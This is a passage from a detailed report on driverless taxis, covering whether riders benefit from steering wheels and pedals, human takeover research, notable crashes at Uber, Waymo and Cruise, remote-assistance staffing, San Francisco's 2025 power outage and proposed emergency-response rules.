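| United States | The maker, or NHTSA for an exemption; states for operation | Compliance with equipment standards, or equivalent safety | Under Zoox's exemption, the ADS and trained remote assistants | 2,500 a year if exempted; no limit if self-certified |

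Germany and Japan require remote human oversight in their general law, whereas the US federal government requires it only as a condition of an exemption. In Germany, a converted Waymo car and a Zoox robotaxi would both need a technical supervisor.

An American certificate or exemption has no force in countries that use type approval, so Tesla could not run the Cybercab in Germany on the basis of its own certificate. Once Regulation 185 is in force, a company could reuse much of the evidence in one safety case in every country that applies the regulation. Sharing a control room between countries would be harder, because NHTSA requires Zoox's remote operators to work in the United States, German law requires a supervisor who can approve manoeuvres, and Chinese guidance sets how many taxis each person may cover.

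## Would a steering wheel and pedals make riders safer?

Shenzhen requires Level 4 cars to keep a manual driving mode, while German and British law can allow cars without one. Which approach is safer depends largely on what a rider would do with a steering wheel or brake pedal if the software failed. Most of the research is about drivers who supervise software or have to take over from it, because robotaxi companies do not let their riders drive. Researchers have also begun to compare the crash rates of driverless and ordinary cars.

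### The argument for keeping the controls

The case for requiring a wheel and pedals, or at least a brake pedal, depends on four claims:

- Driving software sometimes fails in ways that its makers did not foresee.
- Somebody in the car may notice the failure.
- That person can reach the controls and act in time.
- The person's action will turn out better than whatever the car would have done.

A brake pedal prevents a crash only when all four conditions hold in the same incident. Even if that rarely happens, a pedal that saved a few lives would be worth its modest cost if it did no harm, just as airbags are worth having although most never inflate. The argument therefore also depends on how much harm riders could do with the controls.

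The claim about software needs little defence after the recalls at Waymo and Zoox. The claims about people are more doubtful.

### Whether anyone would notice

Nobody can use a brake pedal in an empty car, and robotaxis drive many of their miles empty, for instance on the way to the next rider. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing a street near a school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that the car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty.

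A person on board may not be watching the road. Google learned this in the autumn of 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention at all times, and they knew that cameras were recording them. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they soon trusted the car too much. One turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

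Google looked for ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that would never need a person to take over. Astro Teller, head of its research lab Google X, later said the company removed the steering wheel because people are not a "reliable backup", according to TechRadar's *Google removed its car steering wheel because you can't be trusted*. Google's account includes no figures from the trial, and the company stood to benefit from the conclusion.

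Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. By the end, they were detecting 30% fewer hazards than at the start and reacting more slowly, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The participants also found the task demanding and stressful, so the decline was probably not due to laziness.

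*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on attention during partly automated driving. The experiments had 10 to 184 participants and lasted 2 to 60 minutes, and all but two papers relied on simulators. People who have little to do while waiting for a rare event gradually get worse at noticing it. In older research on such tasks, most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes. The review left out studies in which participants could do something else at the same time, so its results describe people whose only job was to watch.

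Robotaxi riders aren't responsible for watching the road. Many city rides are also shorter than the drives in these experiments, so fatigue matters less than the chance that riders never start watching. They can read or sleep, and half the seats in a Zoox face away from the direction of travel.

Drivers who do watch are quite good at spotting trouble. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They built a model of how drivers brake when they have control, then applied it to the moments before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the software let their car close on the vehicle ahead faster than the model would have.

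Riders can also notice a failure that develops slowly. Fortune (2025) described a Waymo that drove its passenger, Mike Johns, in circles eight times on his way to a flight. Johns saw the problem at once but could do nothing about it. The company's agent could not control the car either, and told him to use his phone app while she tried to get it to pull over. Solving the problem took five to seven minutes. A brake pedal or a working stop button would have ended it in seconds.

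### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of a person failing to take over is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, had a steering wheel, pedals and an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to intervene. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* and the board's full report.

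| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving at about 45 miles per hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Changes its classification and does not predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking | Looking down |
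| About 1 second | Leaves the response to the operator | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | | Starts to steer left |
| Impact | Travelling at 39 miles per hour | |

The operator was streaming a television show. An NTSB official told the board's 2019 meeting that she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, according to Transport Topics. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

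The crash supports part of the argument for keeping controls. The software failed in a way that Uber had not prepared for, and Herzberg would probably have survived if the operator had braked a few seconds earlier. But the operator did not brake in time, even though she had a pedal and was paid to watch the road. A taxi rider, who has no such job, is less likely to be ready to brake.

Uber's reliance on the operator also affected how it built and tested the car. When the software calculated that a collision was unavoidable, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact, because Uber expected the operator to act. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and cut the test crew from two people to one. A person at the controls can therefore make a car less safe if its designers rely on that person to do what the car should do itself. A regulator that required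 a brake pedal would need to prevent manufacturers from relying on riders for safety.

### Reaching the controls in time

Takeover time usually means the time from a warning or visible hazard to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with condition averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

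The 19.79-second figure comes from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. When a crash was imminent, the average fell to 2.25 seconds. Other findings are less encouraging for robotaxi riders. Holding a phone or other device added about 1.3 seconds, and starting with closed eyes added about 1.2, though few studies tested closed eyes. People took a second longer on their first takeover than on their second, and a rider who has to stop a robotaxi would almost certainly be doing it for the first time.

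Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites four manufacturers' data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were mostly testing the cars and were ready to intervene, so their times are closer to the best that people can do than to what a passenger could manage.

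Liang and colleagues also warn against designing for the average, because some drivers need much longer than most. Google cited a NHTSA study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond and take control. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 500 metres in that time. Even in the average time of 2.72 seconds, a car covers 55 metres at 45 miles per hour and 30 metres at 25.

All these figures are for people already in the driver's seat. A Waymo rider usually sits in the back, and a Zoox has no front seats. A rider in the back would have to unbuckle, climb forward and find the pedals, which would take far longer than the 5.6 seconds between the Uber software's first detection of Herzberg and the impact. A wheel and pedals are therefore useless to most robotaxi riders in a sudden hazard. They could help someone in the driver's seat, or in a slow failure such as Johns's, where a minute's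 delay would not have mattered.

Makers could put the controls within riders' reach, for example with a brake pedal or lever at every seat, but no current rule requires this. *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash 'Innovation' by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals*, from the car news site The Drive, criticised NHTSA for not settling how passengers should stop a car that has no pedal. It accepted, though, that removing the pedal probably makes little difference where the company sees no need for a human monitor in the car.

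### Whether the person would do better than the car

A person who takes over in time can still make matters worse. In October 2018 a Waymo test car was travelling at 21 miles per hour in Mountain View, California, when the car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control and swerved right, into the path of a motorcyclist who was overtaking at 28 miles per hour, according to the collision report Waymo (2018) filed with the state. The motorcyclist went to hospital.

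In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive explained that the driver had been watching the car ahead and had not seen the motorcycle. The software had been tracking both, and in Waymo's simulation it would have slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided the crash. Waymo ran that simulation itself and was defending its product after an injury. Still, the collision report clearly shows that the driver, a trained professional, steered into somebody he had not seen.

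*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster takeovers to harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate rise in crashes. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect people reacting fastest in the most dangerous situations. Even so, a short takeover time is poor evidence of a good takeover.

Wang and Zhou's data give some idea of how long the danger lasts. They looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on another vehicle when the driver assistance switched off. For each, they measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked,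 the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

These figures do not show that the drivers were wrong to take over. People take over when a gap is closing quickly, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Wang and Zhou could not observe what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened. But their drivers were behind the wheel, and most were presumably watching the road. A passenger who looks up from a phone would face the same second or two of rising danger with less idea of what was happening.

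The comparison also depends on how well the software drives. If a car drives worse than most people, a passenger's intervention will often help. If it crashes much less often than people do, a frightened passenger who overrides it will more often be mistaken, because many of the manoeuvres that alarm riders will be safe. For example, a rider may not know that the car is braking because it has detected a cyclist on the left.

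### Interference, theft and confusion

Makers, however, argue that riders might tamper with the controls. Waymo's rules forbid riders to touch the wheel, pedals or gear shifter. If a rider does, the car is designed to stop safely and alert the company's support staff, according to InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge'*. Waymo also disables the controls while the software is driving.

Reported cases of people getting into the driver's seat have mostly ended harmlessly. Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo's Driver's Seat. Then He Gets A Call* describes a rider who climbed over the centre console into the driver's seat and soon heard from the company. In March 2024 a man got into a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in Los Angeles and tried to drive it away. According to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024), he could not work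 the controls, and a Waymo representative told him over the car's speaker to leave and then called the police. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that police arrested another man on suspicion of the same thing in January 2025. Waymo describes such attempts as rare, according to the police news site Police1.

The clearest case of harm from working controls involved a Waymo test driver in June 2018. He appeared to doze off after about an hour on a motorway, and his foot seems to have pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving system. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, he did not respond to the warnings, and the car hit the central barrier. Nobody was hurt.

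Confusion over who is driving is a risk whenever a person and a computer can both control the car. Wang and Zhou found that the driver had started to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. Cars with a human driver have to allow this, because the driver must be able to correct the software. In a robotaxi, it would let any rider who touched the controls override a system that was driving properly.

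Riders who cannot drive are a large part of a taxi service's business. Children, blind people and people without licences can all ride in a car without controls, but none of them could safely take over if it had them. Working controls would also create a legal problem for riders who order a robotaxi because they have been drinking, since taking the wheel could make them the driver.

Removing the controls doesn't stop riders from harming themselves in other ways. In June 2026 a passenger in San Francisco took off their seat belt and opened a rear door while their Waymo was moving, according to a crash report published by NHTSA (2026). The car detected the open door and began to slow down.

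Without controls, riders also lose a means of escape. In May 2026 two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco and smashed it with a passenger inside, and the car reportedly did not move after one of them grabbed the bumper (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*). A human taxi driver could have tried to drive away, as could a rider in the front of a car with working controls, at some risk of running over an attacker. A stop button would not have helped, because the car had already stopped.

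There is little direct evidence on how often working controls would help or harm robotaxi riders, mostly because Waymo does not let its riders use the wheel. They have had no chance to prevent a crash with it and little chance to cause one.

### Waymo's crash record

The most thorough independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles with no driver, and human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

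The main difficulty was counting the same kind of crash for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. Companies have had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicate reports, which left 977 incidents from all companies. They then excluded cases that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automated system. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name.

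About 22% met that test, including 89 crashes involving Waymo cars, 64 of them with no driver. That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Judging each report by hand is subjective, and the researchers knew which company's cars they were reading about. But only a very large error would change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. For Waymo to have matched that rate, the researchers would need to have dismissed about 139 serious Waymo crashes as too minor to report.

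Other limits matter more:

- Results differ by city. The crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few miles, it was 4% higher.
- The study covers ordinary streets only, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in those years.
- The human figures include every kind of vehicle at every time of day, with old cars and drunk drivers among them. Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller.
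- Waymo supplied the mileage, since no federal rule requires companies to report it.
- The data end in December 2024, before Waymo's cars had their trouble with school buses and motorway construction zones.

Other studies also found that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. The Waymo researchers whose mileage figures the IIHS used found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and counted two for bodily injury, where ordinary drivers would have had about 26. Using claims avoids the problem of unreported crashes because injured people have a reason to claim. Waymo helped produce both studies and would benefit from a good result, but the IIHS reached a similar conclusion with its own method.

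### What Waymo's record shows about removal

Nearly all of these miles were in cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so Waymo's record is not a direct test of removing them. But riders could not use those controls, and the cars still crashed much less often than cars driven by humans. Taking the disabled controls out of the same car, with the same software, should make little difference to the rider's risk on an ordinary trip.

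Manual controls could make a difference in other situations, such as when somebody has to move a stopped car. A purpose-built vehicle also has different seats, doors, sensors and braking hardware, and its software may come from a company with far less experience than Waymo. Waymo's crash rate doesn't reflect any of these differences.

The record also doesn't show that Waymo's riders would be worse off with working controls, but a rough calculation suggests that even rare misuse could cancel out any benefit. Suppose that riders with working controls would have prevented 10% of the 64 driverless crashes, or about six. That is generous, because the cars were often empty, most riders sit in the back, and IIHS found that Level 4 cars were seldom the main cause of their crashes. Riders would then have prevented one crash for every 7.8 million miles. If a ride averages five miles, they would cancel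 out that benefit by causing one crash in about 1.6 million rides.

Riders in a busy city would probably do at least that much harm. Some get into robotaxis drunk, some bring small children, and a few do strange things for a video. The estimate would be different for a company whose cars crashed as often as human drivers do, because riders would have more crashes to prevent. The case for working controls is therefore stronger for a new company with little evidence of safety than for a company with the safest software. The current foot-control rule applies to every maker, whatever its safety record.

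### Zoox and the Cybercab

Very little evidence exists on vehicles built without manual controls. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles from 2021 to 2024, but Zoox had not published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate. Many of those crashes probably involved Zoox's converted test cars, which have a driver's seat, because its purpose-built fleet was still small.

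Zoox would not need many miles to provide a first answer. At the human rate that IIHS found, a fleet would have about eight police-reportable crashes over the nearly 2 million driverless miles that Zoox covered before its exemption. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so if Zoox had that few, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Its monthly reports to NHTSA should eventually allow this comparison, if the agency publishes both crashes and miles.

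The Cybercab has carried the public only since September 2026, and Tesla has published no crash rate for it. Tesla's record with other cars would be a poor substitute, because those cars have a steering wheel and usually a person behind it who can correct the software.

### How many miles would show a low death rate

Deaths are what the public worries about most, and they are the hardest thing to measure, because human drivers cause so few of them per mile. The US rate was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile. The probability that the fleet drives N miles without a death is then e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a regulator needs enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

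N = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a one in 20 chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. The distance that gives the same odds rises as human driving gets safer. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, it would be 272 million miles.

The federal cap allows an exempted maker to add 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. If each drives 50,000 miles a year, which is plausible for a busy taxi, the fleet's total mileage depends on how quickly the maker can build the vehicles.

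| Fleet | Miles in two years | Share of the 250 million needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox's 105 vehicles of July 2026 | 10.5 million | 4% |
| 2,500 in the first year and 5,000 in the second, built evenly through each year | 250 million | 100% |
| 2,500 in the first year and 5,000 in the second, all ready on the first day of each year | 375 million | 150% |

The cap is therefore just large enough for one maker to reach the target within one exemption, if it builds every vehicle allowed and nobody dies. One death, even one caused by a drunk driver who hit the robotaxi from behind, would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles, more than the fleet would drive even in the fastest case.

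A safe fleet would also often miss the target. A fleet that killed people at half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, and one at a fifth of the human rate would have a 55% chance. A regulator that insisted on a death-free record would reject many good cars, and it would have to let the cars on the road to collect the evidence. It could use injury crashes instead, which are far more common, but a low rate of injury crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths. A fault that appears only at high speed could cause few crashes and kill people in most of them.

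The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for a city taxi because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so a fleet judged on every death in every crash it is part of faces a stricter standard than ordinary drivers do. Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024 without a reported fatal crash are encouraging, but a fleet with the human death rate would have a 55% chance of doing the same.

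Even meeting the target would show only that a fleet's software and vehicles were safe enough. To measure the effect of the controls, a company would have to run two fleets with the same software and let riders use the controls in only one of them. If working controls changed Waymo's crash rate by 10% in either direction, each fleet would have to drive about 1.2 billion miles for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50,000 miles a year per car, two fleets of 4,000 cars each would need nearly six years.

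## What replaces the person who could take over

No company is likely to run that experiment, because none lets its passengers drive. When a company takes the controls away from riders, the human intervention point (the place where a person can stop, correct or take over from the system) moves to other people, most of them outside the car. Waymo did this by disabling the controls in its converted cars, so much of the evidence on these substitutes comes from cars that still have a steering wheel.

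| Substitute | Who acts | Link | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | The ADS | None outside the car | At once | It misjudges the situation or stops in a bad place |
| Stop button | A rider | The car's own wiring, or a phone app | When the ADS finds a place to stop | The car is empty, or the ADS has misunderstood the scene |
| Voice line | A rider and a company agent | Mobile network | Seconds to minutes | The agent is busy or cannot control the car |
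| Remote assistance | A company employee or contractor | Mobile network | Seconds, if somebody is free | Requests pile up, the advice is wrong or the signal drops |
| Fleet-wide halt | The company, or an authority that can order one | Mobile network | Minutes or longer | The order comes late, or cars have nowhere to stop |
| Physical access | Police, firefighters, tow crews, company field staff | None | Minutes to hours | Nobody on the scene can move the car |

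### The automatic stop and the Cruise crash

The automatic stop needs neither a person nor a radio signal, so all the other substitutes depend on it. Companies treat it as the safe default when a car's software cannot determine what to do. A crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 showed how an automatic stop can injure somebody.

A car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with a steering wheel and pedals, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. The ADS wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached about 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

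Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that a camera on the car's left side still showed the woman's legs, but the ADS did not keep track of her after the impact. The car ended its manoeuvre because it detected something wrong with the motion of its wheels. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

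The Cruise car was right to brake to a halt. It dragged the woman when it then tried to reach a better stopping place, as cars often do to reach a minimal risk condition. The safety of a stop therefore depends on how well the car detects what is around and beneath it. A rule that a car must never move after a collision would have protected her, but cars that stayed put after every minor collision would block traffic, including ambulances. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them stay stopped after crashes of this kind.

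A remote worker could hardly have prevented the dragging. A car that speeds up steadily from rest to 7 miles per hour covers 20 feet in about four seconds, which leaves little time to open the video and understand it. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The reporting conditions on Zoox's exemption likewise depend on the company reporting honestly.

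In 2025, Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person right next to a slow-moving car. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the company argued that the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system alerts staff only if the car detects the impact.

### The rider's button

A rider's stop button sends a request to the ADS, which determines where and how to stop. A rider who presses it because the ADS has made an error in interpreting the road is relying on the same software that made the error. A maker could instead connect the button directly to the brakes, but the car would then stop wherever it was.

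If the button does not solve the problem, the rider can talk to an employee over the mobile network. How much that helps depends on what the employee can do.

### Remote assistance

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. According to his office's summary, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven maintained that the automated driving system keeps driving while a remote assistant advises it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the company's driverless trucks must remain safe even if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

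| Company | Where assistants work | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Delay on the link, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Only to recover or reposition a vehicle, or for other short field operations | 333 milliseconds at worst |
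| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines. Human Progress (2026) took the figures as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving on their own. At the ratio in China's 2023 guidance, one person for every three taxis, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people. Waymo's low staffing supports its account of an ordinary day, but it leaves few people to spare when many cars need help at once.

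Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. Each request goes to a free agent with the right certification, who answers within seconds on average. The company says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem itself before the answer arrives. Harder jobs, such as dealing with a collision or the police, go to a more experienced team based entirely in the United States.

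Markey's office worried about the delay on the link, especially from the Philippines, and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters much less when an agent only gives advice, because the agent might need five seconds to understand a scene and reply. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 56 metres in that time, compared with less than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. The companies say that they do not rely on assistants to prevent sudden collisions.

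Wrong advice is a greater danger. The companies assured Markey that their software would ignore unsafe suggestions. But one Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out, according to an NTSB investigation that Markey's office cited. His staff asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence had contributed, but did not establish either. An ADS can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it could not resolve with confidence itself.

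In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that after a collision an alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but that the ADS is designed to pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. Pulling over is the manoeuvre that went wrong at Cruise, so the design is safe only if the car can tell whether somebody is underneath it. Waymo did not explain how the car detects this.

The employee who hears a rider over the voice line may not be the one who can see the road. Motional's assistants can see through the car's outside cameras but have no access to cabin cameras or sound, so a rider who wanted to warn them about a hazard would have to go through someone else.

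None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles request help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the ADS drives. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6%, but these shares do not show whether the total number of sessions fell. Companies can evidently count such requests, because NHTSA required Zoox to report every unplanned instance of remote guidance each month under its 2025 demonstration permission. Without the rate of requests, a regulator cannot work out how many people a company should have on duty to handle a citywide problem.

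### When San Francisco lost power

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut that the utility blamed on a substation fire left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 vehicles had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

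The software was programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But Waymo had also designed the cars to request confirmation from a remote assistant in some cases, a precaution from its early days. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Cars then waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

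The backlog probably formed because requests came in bursts, or because agents looking at gridlocked junctions took far longer than usual to answer. The total number of crossings does not explain it. Over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings is about 11 a minute, and six agents could have kept up if each crossing had needed one 30-second answer. That total excludes cars that never got across.

A jam of robotaxis can make itself worse, because a car waiting for an assistant's answer blocks others, which may then ask for help too. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, observed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company's software and assistants treat each car separately.

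The telephone lines failed along with the remote assistance. One rider stuck in a stalled car tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, according to Transport Topics. City staff, whose backup for remote assistance was Waymo's hotline, spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported, and the mayor had to look for a contact among the company's executives. Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the cars and emergency crews, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

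KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reported that Waymo knew of 62 stalled cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, about one in 13 cars in the affected area. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first would not disclose how many had stalled. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that the city's records could not give a complete picture.

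Waymo then began to send its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for emergency crews, which had already reached more than 25,000 people. The software change deals with the cause of this surge, but it leaves more of the judgement at dark junctions to the ADS, and a flood or an earthquake could set off a surge of different questions. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

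### Stopping the whole fleet

Waymo suspended its service that Saturday evening and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company should have stopped the service earlier.

A company can halt a fleet much faster than it can answer hundreds of separate questions, since one instruction goes to every car. But somebody has to decide when to give it. Halting early loses fares and strands riders, but if the company waits too long, cars will already be stuck in traffic with nowhere to park. A halt also needs a working network, and the power cut knocked out some mobile service as well as the traffic lights. Companies say that a car that loses its connection will find a safe place to stop. If hundreds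 of cars did so at once, some would stop on streets that fire engines need.

### Driving into emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's Administrator, rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". NHTSA told the developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of the month. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, noted that the letter named no company and set no performance standard.

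According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene that crews had not yet marked off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote assistant guided it back out, and the crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox's permission barred its cars from operating in heavy smoke, but such a limit works only if the car detects the smoke.

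The reporting system worked better than the car. Zoox reported the event to NHTSA within five days, as its permission required. Its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July, the day before NHTSA's letter, and all 105 vehicles had new software by 15 July. Zoox said it had found no similar events. It had also started keeping its cars away from active fires, which depends on someone telling the company where the fires are.

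Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that month to turn such cooperation into a legal duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require companies to:

- answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, at any hour;
- keep their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official notice, for up to 72 hours at a time;
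- give emergency agencies a guide and a short rescue sheet that explain how to contact the company, reach the occupants, and move, disable and tow the car.

NHTSA would have two years to write a minimum standard for all of these tasks, and a year later no company could operate a car that failed to meet it. Vehicles already on the road could get one extra year.

The hotline rule directly addresses the 53-minute wait. The two-minute rule is demanding but feasible where traffic is moving, because the bill lets cars drive on to leave the area, and a car at 25 miles per hour covers more than a kilometre in two minutes. The rule would do little for cars that are already stuck. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Fischer reported that NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance on emergency crews and remote assistance.

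### Moving a car that has no wheel

Firefighters can call Waymo to have a remote worker move a stalled car. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told a city hearing that crews cannot always get through and that remote workers sometimes cannot move the car, according to KQED. Firefighters then have to move it themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's crews were doing too much of this work.

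Those crews could at least get in and drive, but they can't do that with a Zoox vehicle, and the alternatives are slower. If the ADS is working, a remote assistant can suggest a path and let the ADS drive the car away, as in Las Vegas. A Zoox field employee can come and drive the car with a remote control. A tow crew can lift it, but if nobody can release the brakes, the crew has to put the wheels on dollies or use a flatbed truck.

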